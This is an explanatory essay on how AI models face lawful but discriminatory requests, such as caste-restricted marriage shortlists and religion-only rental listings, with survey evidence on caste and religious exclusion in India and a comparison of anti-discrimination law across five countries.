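# How AI models should respond to legal but discriminatory requests that local custom accepts

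## What is a legal but discriminatory request?

Some people who use AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude to write marriage profiles, rental listings or job advertisements want the text to sort others by caste, religion or ethnicity. Such a request is legal but discriminatory if it breaks no law where the user lives. Often the user's neighbours would also find it ordinary. In another country the same request might be illegal, or legal but widely despised, and the model often does not know which country the user is in.

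Three invented cases show the range:

- A family in Pune, a city in western India, wants a marriage profile for their daughter and a shortlist of possible husbands restricted to their own caste.
- A landlord in Mumbai wants a listing for a flat, open to "vegetarian Hindu families only".
- A shop owner wants a job advertisement that invites applications only from his own community.

Two variants change the setting but barely change the wording. In one, the landlord sends exactly the same message from Brooklyn. In the other, the people choosing belong to a very small group, either a housing trust that lets only to Parsis (India's Zoroastrian community, descended from Persian migrants) or members of a tiny religious diaspora looking for spouses of their own faith.

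### What makes a request discriminatory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition on which an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. "Legal but discriminatory" uses the word in this sense, so calling the Pune family's request discriminatory describes what they are doing and leaves open whether they should do it. In everyday speech, calling something discrimination condemns it, but many philosophers use the word without that judgment and can speak of permissible discrimination without contradiction. Other definitions exist, and some include a moral judgment. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry quotes the legal scholar Wouter Vandenhole, who found no universally accepted definition in the international treaties on discrimination.

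All three cases fit the thin definition, even when the person choosing has an innocent-sounding explanation. If the Mumbai landlord turns away a Muslim couple who find a better flat the next day, they have still lost this one, and on a common view that is enough of a disadvantage. The landlord may mainly worry about cooking smells, or the shop owner about customers who prefer to deal with one of their own, but the trait need not be the main reason for the decision. A business motive doesn't change the classification either. A restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of one race because his customers are racist still seems to discriminate, even if he only wants profit.

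However, the encyclopedia's entry treats nepotism (hiring one's own relatives) as distinct from discrimination. A shop owner who hires only his cousins is therefore in a different position from one who hires only members of his community, though the line may be hard to draw where a community is made up of distant relatives.

Lawyers and philosophers divide discrimination into two kinds. Direct discrimination (in US law, disparate treatment) means treating people worse because of the group trait itself. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without good reason. The encyclopedia's example is a rule of hiring only people with a high school diploma in a place where fewer Black than white people have finished high school. A minimum height for firefighters excludes more women than men, but whether it is indirect discrimination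 may depend on whether the job requires that height.

The Mumbai listing contains both kinds. "Hindu" is direct. "Vegetarian" is neutral on its face, but it would exclude most Muslims and Christians, along with the many Hindus who eat meat. It can work as a proxy, a seemingly neutral trait that stands in for membership of a group. Surnames, addresses and vaguer language can also be proxies. In fieldwork on Kolkata's marriage market, described in *The Digital Ghatak*, Sen found that families who filter matrimonial websites for a "good family background" are using the phrase as code for caste purity, inherited wealth and upper-class respectability.

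Proxies are hard for a model to judge because they hide the motive. If the landlord deletes "Hindu" and keeps "vegetarian", he may not want meat in his kitchen, or he may want a politer way to keep Muslims out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second kind of case intentional indirect discrimination, and gives the example of an employer who sets a height rule to exclude women. It also reports that some philosophers think using a proxy that picks out every member of a group and nobody else is neither direct nor indirect discrimination and needs its own category. Diet in Mumbai is a much less exact proxy than that, though a surname might come closer.

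People also dispute which traits count, and law and philosophy handle the question differently. A protected characteristic is a trait on which a given law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen observe in *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle* that discrimination laws usually cover traits like race, caste and sex but not traits like loyalty to a sports team. Protection also depends on the activity. For example, a law against choosing tenants by religion does not restrict whom people marry.

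Philosophers look for a principle behind such lists. One proposal is that the trait must be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people deal with one another across many areas of life. Another is that the trait must mark out a disadvantaged group. If the Parsi trust turns away an applicant from a large and prosperous Hindu community, that is discrimination on the first view, since religion is salient in India whichever group is turned away, but it may not be on the second.

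An exclusionary request is a request for help in favouring or excluding people because of a group they belong to. The term covers all the cases above, lawful or not. It includes favouring because, when there is only one flat or job to give, favouring one person usually means excluding another. It does not cover a student's question about how caste works or a novelist's scene with a bigoted landlord, because helping with those does not deny anyone a flat or a job.

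### Caste

Caste is a system of ranked, hereditary groups in South Asia and its diaspora. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models judge marriage matches, describes a hierarchy with four classical orders, or varnas: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders and merchants) and Shudras (labourers). Each varna contains many sub-castes. The Dalits, long treated as "untouchable", and the Adivasis, India's indigenous communities, are outside and below the four varnas.

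People inherit their caste from their parents, and neither money nor education changes it. Endogamy, or marriage only within one's own group, keeps the groups separate from one generation to the next, and families have mostly maintained it by arranging marriages. So the Pune request, which looks like the most private of the three, involves the practice that perpetuates caste. Matchmaking websites have not ended the practice. Many list caste as a standard search field, and marriages between the top and bottom of the hierarchy remain rare and sometimes provoke violence. Naik and colleagues also repeat earlier scholars' warning against treating caste as a form of race, because caste works through ideas of ritual purity and through endogamy in ways that race does not. A model that has learned to spot racial exclusion in American housing advertisements may not recognise a caste preference in a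 marriage profile.

### Lawful and accepted are separate questions

People discussing these cases often confuse whether the law permits an act with whether local people accept it. Local people may condemn a legal act or accept an illegal one.

| | Locally accepted | Locally condemned |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | The Pune family's same-caste shortlist; the Mumbai listing; the shop owner's advertisement; the tiny diaspora's search for same-faith spouses | A message telling a gay son not to come to a family gathering, in a city where most people would find that cruel |
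| **Unlawful** | A notice keeping Dalits away from a shared water tap, in a village where the neighbours go along with it | The "vegetarian Hindu families only" listing, posted in Brooklyn |

The classifications of the two landlords and the shop owner rest on working assumptions about the law, and a statute or a court ruling could change any of them. The Parsi trust belongs with the Mumbai listing on the same assumption. The village example is more certain because India made untouchability a crime decades ago. Caste exclusion persists despite the ban, both openly and in less visible forms, as Naik and colleagues report.

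The columns are less clear-cut than the rows, because whether a request counts as accepted depends on who is asked. The Brooklyn landlord's relatives may see nothing odd in a listing that would appal the rest of the street. What people profess can also differ from what they do. Kolkata's educated middle class has long prided itself on having risen above caste, but Sen argues that caste endogamy survived there because people spoke of culture and refinement instead. A same-caste shortlist therefore seems to be accepted in Kolkata in practice, though many of the same families might be embarrassed to see it written down.

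The top left cell, where the act is lawful and locally accepted, is the hard one. In each of the other cells, something outside the model's own judgment counts against helping. If the act is unlawful, a developer can point to the law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a small set of rules that no customer can override. These are mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could violate laws. If the act is lawful but locally condemned, the condemnation is some evidence that something is wrong with it. OpenAI's October 2026 revision added "care" to the model's core values. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

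No law forbids the Pune family's shortlist, and the relevant social norm, if anything, favours helping them. The family are doing something ordinary that matters a great deal to them. But a Dalit engineer in the same city may suit their daughter in every respect but caste, and they will never hear his name. He is not part of the conversation and will probably never learn that it took place. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the October revision, that it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, and the family's request seems to be one.

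The two variants complicate the hard cell in different ways. The Brooklyn message is identical to the Mumbai one, so a model that relies on local law and custom has to work out where the message comes from, perhaps with only a currency sign or street name to go on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer. The minority variant keeps the same form of exclusion but changes how serious it is. Someone whom the Parsi trust turns away can look for housing in the rest of the city, and members of a very small faith may fear that marriage outside the group will end it. People disagree about whether facts like these should change the model's answer.

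### Who is asking, and what a model can do

Up to three parties can be involved in a request. The developer is the company that makes the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator is a business that builds a product on the model, such as a matrimonial website with a chat assistant. The user is the person who uses that product. (OpenAI's documents, confusingly, call the operator the "developer".) When their instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October revision of the spec with the earlier text and found this order fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic calls the same three parties the "principals" of its model, Claude.

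The roles matter because the exclusion can reach the model in different ways. The Pune family might type their request into ChatGPT. Or they might use a matrimonial site whose operator has told the model to match within caste, so the family never has to mention caste. A property portal could send the model listings in bulk, with no landlord typing a request. OpenAI acknowledges that in products built on its models, the assistant cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the business sending the text.

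*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, distinguishes principals, on whose behalf the model acts, from others whose interests it should give weight to. The person excluded by a discriminatory request, such as a rejected tenant, is one of the others. His interests may count, but he cannot give the model an instruction, correct a false assumption about himself or complain about the answer.

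A model can respond to an exclusionary request by helping fully, helping partially or declining. For the Mumbai listing, full help means writing it as the landlord asked, and declining means not writing it, whether or not the model gives a reason. Partial help means doing the legitimate part of the task, leaving out the exclusion and telling the user about the omission. The model would describe the flat, the rent and the deposit, omit "Hindu families only", and tell the landlord that it had done so. The definition includes telling the landlord because he would otherwise have to discover the change himself, perhaps after the listing had gone out.

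A model can easily separate the discriminatory part of a listing or a job advertisement from the rest. In the Pune request, it can write the daughter's profile without mentioning caste, but it can't separate the caste restriction from the shortlist. The purpose of the shortlist is to apply that restriction, and without it the family would get a different list from the one they wanted.

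## How common are these norms, and what do they do to the people excluded?

In India, 5.4% of married women aged 15 to 49 said their husband was from another caste, according to The Hindu's *Just 5% of Indian marriages are inter-caste*. The share was under 1% in Madhya Pradesh and over 11% in Gujarat and Bihar. The figures come from the India Human Development Survey, which an Indian research council and the University of Maryland carry out in more than 42,000 households.

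Each woman decided for herself what counted as a different caste. According to Ideas for India, the question was "Is your husband's family the same caste as your natal family?" Sonalde Desai, a demographer at the research council, told The Hindu that the same person may give a broad caste name one day and a sub-caste the next, and be correct both times. So one woman might count a marriage between two sub-castes as inter-caste, while another might not.

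The figure is also old. It comes from interviews in 2011–12, and the India Human Development Survey's *IHDS Newsletter Mar 2025* (2025) dates the next round of fieldwork to 2022–24. Newer evidence exists for one state, Telangana in southern India, where a door-to-door survey in 2024 collected data on about 35.5 million people. About 5.6% of households reported an inter-caste marriage, according to Open Magazine's *Telangana Caste Survey Finds Inter-Caste Marriage Remains Rare*. The earlier figure is a share of married women rather than households, but there is no sign of a large change between the two.

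Researchers disagree about the long-term trend in inter-caste marriage. ThePrint's *Chances of an inter-caste marriage go up if groom's mother is educated* reports a rate of 5.82% in 2011 and no upward trend over four decades. *Exploring the Myth of Mixed Marriages in India*, which used the survey's 2005 round, found that the proportion had doubled in about 25 years. The practical difference is small, since a doubling to around 5% would be a rise of two or three percentage points in a generation.

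Inter-caste marriage is unusually common in some communities. In Telangana, 12% of households among the Iyengars and Iyers, two Brahmin communities, reported one (Rediff, *Inter-caste marriages*, 2026). The state's expert group thought city life and education might explain this. But the Reddys and Velamas, who are also privileged and own much of the land, were well below the state average, so wealth alone doesn't seem to weaken the norm.

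### What people say they want

Ray, Chaudhuri and Sahai (2017) found in *Whose education matters* that parents had arranged 73% of the marriages in the 2011–12 data, and that almost 70% of the women first met their husbands on the day of the wedding or of the ceremony at which a bride joins her husband's household. A low rate of inter-caste marriage therefore reflects what families want more than what brides and grooms would choose alone.

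Most Indians also think other people should keep to the norm. In a nationwide 2019–20 survey for Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021), 64% of adults said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into another caste, and 62% said the same about men. About 80% said it was at least somewhat important in each case. Answers about marriage between religions were similar, and 99% of married respondents had a spouse of their own faith.

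Views varied widely by region. In central India, 82% thought it very important to stop men from marrying out of caste, compared with 35% in the South. Differences by education and city living were smaller, with about half of college graduates and of city dwellers giving that answer. Young adults were only somewhat less likely to object, as 59% of 18- to 25-year-olds wanted to stop women from marrying out, compared with 67% of those over 35.

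Answers on matrimonial websites are closer to decisions about one's own wedding than opinions about what one's community should do, because they affect which profiles a person sees. Rajadesingan, Mahalingam and Jurgens (2019), in *Smart, Responsible, and Upper Caste Only*, collected 313,308 profiles of Hindus in India and the United States from Shaadi.com, a leading Indian matrimonial site. When they register, users can tick a box to say that they aren't particular about a partner's caste.

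Relatives write many of the profiles, so the researchers could compare generations by pairing self-written profiles with family-written ones that matched on caste, education, income and other traits. About 24% of the people writing for themselves were open to any caste, compared with 21% of the families. The gap is real but modest, and people who write their own profiles may have been more liberal to begin with. Brahmins were the least open group.

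Emigration didn't weaken the preference. Among people who wrote their own profiles, 14% in the United States were open to marrying outside their caste, compared with 23% of closely matched people in India. Indians raised in America were more open than recent arrivals. Rajadesingan and colleagues suggest that some members of a minority hold on to caste as part of their cultural identity. A user's location may therefore be a poor guide for a model inferring which customs the user follows.

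These percentages probably understate openness, because the site's default setting is "not open" and some users will not have changed it. After adjusting for income, education and other traits, Rajadesingan and colleagues also found southern states less open than northern ones, whereas southerners in Pew's survey were by far the least opposed to inter-caste marriage. The adjustment may explain part of this conflict. The two populations also differ, since Pew interviewed adults in general, while a matrimonial site attracts people who want an arranged match.

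### What people do, and what it costs them

Economists have also studied how families choose whom to consider for marriage. For *Marry for What?* (2012), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues interviewed 783 families who had placed matrimonial advertisements in a large Bengali newspaper in 2002–03. Each family showed them the letters it had received, ranked a sample of them and said which it meant to pursue. Because the researchers read the same letters as the family, they could estimate how much each trait affected the family's choices.

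Families answered about 28% of letters on average, but sharing the family's caste raised a man's chance of a reply by 13 percentage points and a woman's by 17, with everything else in the letter held equal. By these estimates, a bride's family was as likely to answer a man of their own caste with no education as a man of another caste with a master's degree. For a groom's family, a shared caste mattered about twice as much as the difference between a woman who called herself "very beautiful" and one who called herself "decent-looking". The sample was urban and well-off, and about 85% had a college degree.

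However, about a third of the families showed no detectable preference for their own caste, and roughly a quarter to a third of the advertisements included the phrase "caste no bar".

The study's most surprising result concerns who ends up with whom. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of caste preference. With a vertical preference, everyone wants a spouse of higher caste. With a horizontal one, everyone wants a spouse of their own. The researchers' model multiplies the value of a match on other traits, such as education, by a caste term:

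A(i, j) = 1 + α[β(2 − j) − γ(i − j)²]

Here i is the chooser's caste and j is the spouse's, with 1 for the higher caste and 2 for the lower. The number α measures how much caste matters overall, β how much people value a high-ranking spouse, and γ how much they dislike any difference in caste. If β is zero, the preference is purely horizontal, and if γ is zero, it is purely vertical.

If preferences are vertical, meaning that everyone prefers a spouse of higher caste, a well-educated person of low caste can trade that education for caste by marrying a high-caste person with less schooling. If preferences are horizontal, meaning that people prefer a spouse of their own caste, the result depends on who is available. When each caste has similar numbers of eligible men and women at each level of education, almost everyone can find an equally educated spouse within their caste, so they give up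 almost nothing by insisting on it.

The Bengali preferences were mostly horizontal. To see which marriages these preferences would produce, Banerjee and colleagues simulated the whole market with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a standard matching procedure. Each man proposes to the woman he ranks highest, each woman keeps her best offer and rejects the others, and the rejected men propose to their next choice. The process ends with a "stable" set of couples, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their partners.

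With the estimated preferences, about 95% of the simulated couples shared a caste. When the researchers removed caste from the preferences and reran the procedure, the share fell to 20%. People married different individuals, but their spouses were much the same in other respects. The share of couples with equal education rose from 55% to 60%, and the average gaps in age and height barely changed.

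This helps explain why the norm has lasted. Families give up little by following it, so Banerjee and colleagues see no reason to expect economic growth alone to end it. The result is also limited evidence about harm. In the simulation, a man whom other castes reject usually finds a comparable wife in his own. But only 3 to 4% of the families in the sample were Dalit (officially "Scheduled Castes"), and the researchers note that numbers of men and women are less balanced in the smaller and lower-ranked castes, although the effect looked small there too. The simulation also cannot measure humiliation, or the effect on a society of keeping its families apart.

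Real couples married within their caste less often than simulated ones did. Among those who married within a year of advertising, only about 70% chose someone of their own caste, and many of the exceptions were love matches that the parents hadn't arranged. The other 30% or so is far above the national figure of 5% for marriages between castes. The families were unusually educated and urban, and the researchers counted narrow sub-castes as separate, which a woman answering the national survey might not do.

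Sen reports that lower-caste professionals in Kolkata described upper-caste families who attributed the professionals' success to an "undue benefit" of India's reservation policy, which sets aside university places and government jobs for disadvantaged castes. These families treated a candidate's degree as a reason to dismiss him, when it should have made him more attractive. The norm also harms people inside the group who want a partner from outside it. Rajadesingan and colleagues cite research on inter-caste couples who lost their families' support or faced violence, including murder.

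### Housing

Landlords' preferences are harder to survey than families', but Pew has asked people whom they would accept as neighbours. Among those who weren't themselves from the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes (the official term for Adivasis), 72% would accept a Dalit neighbour and 21% would not. The share who would not was 29% among Brahmins and 41% among Jains. Religion divided people more than caste did, with 36% of Hindus and 54% of Jains unwilling to accept a Muslim neighbour.

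In western India, 62% of Hindus said they would live near a Muslim, so a listing for "vegetarian Hindu families only" may not reflect what Mumbai as a whole accepts. But landlords can exclude Muslims without majority support. If a third of landlords do, a Muslim couple loses a third of the flats, and perhaps more in the districts where those landlords cluster.

An audit study tests behaviour directly by changing only a group marker, such as a surname, and measuring how treatment changes. In *Urban Rental Housing Market*, Thorat, Banerjee and colleagues (2015) had home-seekers with upper-caste Hindu, Dalit and Muslim identities approach landlords and agents in and around Delhi. Muslims met the most refusals, followed by Dalits and then upper-caste Hindus. Some landlords offered worse terms instead of refusing, which a count of refusals would miss.

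The practice also occurs outside India. Japan's Ministry of Justice surveyed foreign residents and published the results in 2017. Of those who had looked for housing in the previous five years, about 39% said that someone had turned them down for being foreign, and about 27% had given up on a property after seeing a notice that barred foreigners. Fewer than a quarter of the people contacted responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true rates could be lower. In Singapore, BBC News (2014) counted more than 160 advertisements that ruled out Indians or mainland Chinese on one property website. That count excludes landlords who apply the same rule without advertising it.

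### Work

In the best-known Indian hiring audit, *The Legacy of Social Exclusion* (2007), Thorat and Attewell answered newspaper advertisements for private-sector jobs with equally qualified applications under high-caste Hindu, Dalit and Muslim names. The odds of a favourable response were about two-thirds as high for Dalit names as for high-caste names, and about one-third as high for Muslim names.

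A second audit found less discrimination. For *Labor Market Discrimination in Delhi* (2009), Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues sent fictitious applications for software and call-centre jobs. They found no clear caste gap in software. In call centres, upper-caste applicants did better than applicants from the "Other Backward Classes", a large official category of disadvantaged castes ranked above Dalits, and the gap for Dalits was weaker. The study detected no discrimination against applicants with Muslim names. The sectors may differ because employers can check programming skill fairly easily, while judgments of manner and accent leave more room for prejudice.

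Both audits are more than fifteen years old and covered jobs that employers advertised publicly. The shop owner who hires only from his own community probably wouldn't appear in such a study, because many jobs in shops like his go to people the owner already knows.

In Telangana's newer survey, nearly half of Scheduled Caste workers are daily wage labourers, against about one in ten among the "General" castes at the top of the official classification, Open Magazine reports. Schooling also differs enormously between communities. In some castes about three-quarters of young people attend English-medium schools, while in others fewer than 30% do. An employer who treated every applicant alike would still hire unequally from these groups, so the gap in daily wage labour can't be read as a measure of biased hiring. But it does show that a Dalit applicant whom a shop owner turns away has, on average,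 fewer good alternatives than a Brahmin applicant in the same position.

### What the excluded groups say

Surveys that report a norm as widely accepted usually combine answers from the people who apply it and the people it excludes. Pew's figures by caste partly separate the two groups.

| Share of Indian adults who… | Brahmins | Other General castes | Other Backward Classes | Scheduled Castes and Tribes |
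|---|---|---|---|---|
| think it very important to stop women marrying out of caste | 66% | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| would not accept a Dalit neighbour | 29% | 22% | 19% | not asked |
| see a lot of discrimination against Scheduled Castes | 17% | 19% | 17% | 26% |
| felt caste discrimination themselves in the past year | 13% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

Groups at the bottom of the caste hierarchy support marrying within one's caste about as firmly as Brahmins do. Anyone who argues that upper castes simply impose endogamy on everyone else has to explain that 62%. Pew didn't ask people for their reasons, which may differ. A Dalit father may want his daughter to marry a Dalit because he shares the ideal, or because he fears what an upper-caste family would do to her.

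Hindus and Muslims largely share a norm of marrying within their own faith, but they share a norm of living apart to a lesser degree. 80% of Muslims and 67% of Hindus want to stop women from marrying outside the faith. Yet 78% of Muslims would accept a Hindu neighbour, while only 57% of Hindus would accept a Muslim one. The Pune family can therefore fairly say that most of the people they rule out follow a similar rule, but the Mumbai landlord has a weaker claim to that defence.

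The low numbers in the last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Only 17% of people from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes said they had felt caste discrimination in the past year. But The Hindu reports that in the India Human Development Survey, 30% of rural households and 20% of urban ones said they practised untouchability. The surveys are years apart and used different questions, so both figures may be accurate. People also don't always notice when they have been excluded, as with the Dalit engineer in Pune.

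People may also not call something discrimination if they have always lived with it. In central India, where opposition to inter-caste marriage is strongest, 13% of adults see a lot of discrimination against Scheduled Castes, compared with 30% in the South, where opposition is weakest. Pew Research Center's data can't establish why, but it seems unlikely that members of these castes face the least discrimination where their neighbours most oppose inter-caste marriage.

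## Where are such requests lawful?

So far we have assumed that the Mumbai listing and the shop owner's advertisement are lawful. In India that is mostly true, with an important exception for Dalits. In Britain and the United States, the law does not restrict the Pune family but would usually prohibit both the listing and the advertisement.

### India

Article 15 of India's Constitution, in force since 1950, forbids the state to discriminate by religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. One clause also binds private people, but it covers access to places such as shops, restaurants, hotels and wells, and doesn't mention private homes or jobs. Statutes forbid private employers to discriminate on some grounds, such as sex and disability, but no national statute forbids them to discriminate by religion, or by caste in general.

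Article 17 goes much further for one group by abolishing untouchability and forbidding anyone, including private citizens, to practise it. Under the Protection of Civil Rights Act of 1955, keeping someone out of a job or a home on the ground of untouchability is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. If the victim belongs to a Scheduled Caste, the court presumes that untouchability was the ground unless the accused proves otherwise. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 carries longer sentences. In 2015, Parliament made social and economic boycotts offences under this Act, which defines an economic boycott to include refusing to do business with someone.

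A landlord who wrote "no Dalits" would therefore risk prosecution, but "Vegetarian Hindu families only" mainly excludes Muslims and Christians, whom neither Act protects. The official definition of a Scheduled Caste covers only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so it excludes even Dalits whose families converted to Islam or Christianity.

The shop owner's legal position is less certain. If he hires only from his own community, he turns away Dalits along with everyone else. A Dalit applicant could rely on the presumption about untouchability, but the owner could answer that he turned away Brahmins too.

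The best-known ruling on community-only housing is the Supreme Court of India's *Zoroastrian Co-operative Housing Society Limited v. District Registrar Co-operative Societies* (2005). The society dates from 1926 and built homes in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, under a rule that only Parsis could be members. A member wanted to sell his inherited plot to a builders' association in breach of that rule, and the society refused. The Gujarat High Court ruled against the society twice, but the Supreme Court reversed both decisions.

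The argument depended on what "public policy" means. The state's cooperative law opens membership only to people who qualify under a society's own rules, and it doesn't forbid a religious qualification. The judges held that they had to look for public policy in that statute, not in the Constitution's general commitment to equality. Constitutional rights normally protect people against the state, and a housing society isn't part of the state. Its members do have a constitutional right to form an association, and the man who wanted to sell had accepted the Parsi-only rule when he joined.

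The judges called housing societies for one religion "somewhat retrograde" in secular India and took the worry about ghettos seriously, but they left any change to the legislatures. They also described how officials had once encouraged the practice. The officials had advised founders of housing societies to look for a bond of common habits among members, and had observed that in India this bond was most often found in a community or caste.

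The ruling concerned a cooperative society, but it supports treating the Parsi housing trust as lawful. Its reasoning also gives a tenant rejected by an individual landlord little basis for a challenge. *Discrimination by housing societies*, a post on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, treats the judgment as endorsing a trend in Mumbai, where housing societies have turned away Muslims and meat-eaters since the city's 1993 bombings.

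The Mumbai listing would become unlawful without a new statute if the courts accepted an argument by Gautam Bhatia, a constitutional lawyer. In *Indian Medical Association v. Union of India* (2011), the Supreme Court read the word "shops" in Article 15 broadly enough to include private colleges. Bhatia has argued that a landlord who offers a flat to the public is in a similar position. Parliament could also legislate, but it never passed the general equality law that the politician Shashi Tharoor proposed in 2016.

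Indian law doesn't restrict whom the Pune family can shortlist, but it does limit what they can do if their daughter disagrees. In *Shakti Vahini v. Union of India* (2018), the Supreme Court held that two adults who want to marry don't need the consent of their family, community or clan.

### The United States

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids landlords from refusing tenants because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or having children. A section of the U.S. Code, *Effective dates of certain prohibitions*, exempts from this rule owners who live in a building with no more than four households, and some owners of three or fewer single-family houses who don't use an estate agent.

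However, the exemption doesn't cover advertising. A separate rule makes it unlawful to "make, print, or publish" a notice that indicates a religious preference, and small landlords must obey it too. The federal housing department's *Advertising and Marketing* confirms that an advertisement can break the law even if the property is exempt. So if the Brooklyn landlord lives upstairs in a three-flat house, federal law lets him turn away a Muslim couple but doesn't let him advertise for "Hindu families only".

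New York City's human rights law is stricter. It exempts only two-family houses where the owner or the owner's family lives in one of the homes, and only if the owner hasn't advertised the flat to the public, so even a landlord with such a house would lose the exemption by posting the listing. Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Exempted Dwellings*, a guide for volunteer lawyers, warns that a landlord who is exempt from the Fair Housing Act may still be liable for racial discrimination under another federal statute.

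An American equivalent of the Parsi trust would rely on a different exemption. According to the text printed after the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the provision of brokerage services*, a religious organisation may reserve its non-commercial housing for people of its own faith, unless it restricts membership of the religion by race, colour or national origin. This could be a problem for Parsis, because many regard membership as a matter of descent and don't accept converts.

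Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to choose staff by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or to advertise such a preference. Religious organisations may prefer members of their own faith, and any employer may choose by religion, sex or national origin, but not race, in the rare case where the job genuinely requires it. Title VII does not cover smaller employers, but New York State's human rights law has covered employers of every size since 2020.

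None of these federal statutes mentions caste. In February 2023 Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination by name, in employment, housing and public places. California's legislature passed a similar bill later that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. He called it unnecessary because state law already banned discrimination based on ancestry, religion and other traits, which he said should cover caste. If he was right, a Californian employer who hires only Brahmins is breaking the law. But a worker there, unlike one in Seattle, would have to persuade a court that caste falls under one of those other traits.

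### Great Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers employers of every size and protects religion and race, which it defines to include ethnic origins. It would forbid the shop owner's advertisement unless the job genuinely required someone from the community.

Caste isn't on the Act's list, but in 2014 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Tirkey v Chandhok* that "ethnic origins" can cover some caste cases, because caste often involves descent. The claimant, Permila Tirkey, was an Adivasi woman whose employers had brought her from India to work in their English home. In 2015 a tribunal awarded her about £184,000 in unpaid wages. In 2018 the government chose to rely on rulings like this one rather than add caste to the Act by name.

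The Act bars most landlords from choosing tenants by religion, but it makes an exception for small premises where the tenant would share facilities with the landlord or the landlord's family. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a Jewish family who let part of their house only to practising Jews, because a tenant would share the kitchen and might compromise their kosher food. A vegetarian Hindu household could have a similar reason for choosing a Hindu lodger. The exception doesn't cover race, so a landlord who could lawfully ask for a Hindu lodger might break the law by asking for one of his own caste.

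British law also gives minority housing charities fairly wide latitude to favour their own communities. In *R (Z) v Hackney London Borough Council* (2020), the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing association's policy of giving priority to Orthodox Jews. A mother outside the community had complained that her family had to wait while suitable homes went to Orthodox families. The judges accepted that the policy addressed real disadvantages that Orthodox Jews faced, including hostility and cramped housing. A Parsi trust in London would need similar evidence of disadvantage.

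### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's parliament passed a law against workplace discrimination on 8 January 2025 (Singapore Government Gazette, *Workplace Fairness Act 2025*, 2025), but it is not yet in force. In November 2025, parliament passed a second bill, on how workers can bring claims. Tay (2025), in *Parliament passes second Workplace Fairness Bill, paving way for roll-out in end-2027*, reported that both would take effect at the end of 2027, and Yuen and Chia give the same date in their guide for employers, *Workplace Fairness Act*.

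Until then, employers have only guidelines without the force of law, according to Global Law Experts' *Workplace Fairness Act*. The Act will protect race and religion, but firms with fewer than 25 employees will be exempt at first, so the shop owner could probably keep hiring from his own community. The Act doesn't apply to landlords, and no other Singaporean statute generally forbids them to choose tenants by race or religion. In public housing, the government itself has capped each ethnic group's share of the flats in a block since 1989 to prevent segregation, and the cap sometimes stops an owner from selling to a buyer from another group.

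Japan has no general law against private discrimination. Its 1947 Constitution guarantees equality, but in the *Mitsubishi Plastics* case of 1973 the Supreme Court held that the guarantee doesn't directly apply between private parties. The company had rejected a trainee who concealed his past as a student activist, and the judges said employers could generally choose whom to hire unless a statute prohibited it. Later statutes restrict discrimination in hiring by sex and some other traits, but not by religion or ethnicity.

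A landlord in Japan can lose a lawsuit for rejecting a tenant even without breaking a specific statute, because judges can treat the refusal as an ordinary civil wrong. In 2007, the Kyoto District Court ordered a landlord to pay a South Korean woman 1.1 million yen for refusing to rent to her because of her nationality.

### How the answers compare

The table assumes that the landlord and the shop owner are private individuals and that the shop is small.

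| | Same-caste shortlist for marriage | "Vegetarian Hindu families only" | Job advertisement for one community |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | Lawful, though the couple decide (*Shakti Vahini*, 2018) | Probably lawful (*Zoroastrian Co-operative*, 2005), but a crime if it enforces untouchability (Protection of Civil Rights Act, 1955) | Probably lawful, with the same exception (1955 Act; Atrocities Act, 1989) |
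| **United States (New York)** | Lawful; housing and employment statutes don't reach it (Fair Housing Act, 1968; Title VII, 1964) | Unlawful to advertise, even for an exempt landlord (Fair Housing Act, 1968) | Unlawful (New York State Human Rights Law, all employers since 2020) |
| **Great Britain** | Lawful; outside the Equality Act (2010) | Unlawful, except in some shared homes (Equality Act, 2010) | Unlawful, unless the job requires it (Equality Act, 2010) |
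| **Singapore** | Lawful; the Workplace Fairness Act (2025) covers only work | No general ban; the same Act doesn't cover landlords | Lawful for now; the Act is due in force at the end of 2027, with small firms exempt at first |
| **Japan** | Lawful; marriage rests on the couple's consent (Constitution, Article 24, 1947) | No specific ban, but a risk of damages (Kyoto District Court, 2007) | No general ban (*Mitsubishi Plastics*, 1973) |

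All five countries leave people free to choose a spouse by caste or religion. Where a state interferes, it tends to stop people from marrying outside their group. In Malaysia, for example, Islamic family law forbids a Muslim woman to marry a non-Muslim. A model that helps the Pune family with their shortlist is therefore very unlikely to help anyone break the law, wherever they live.

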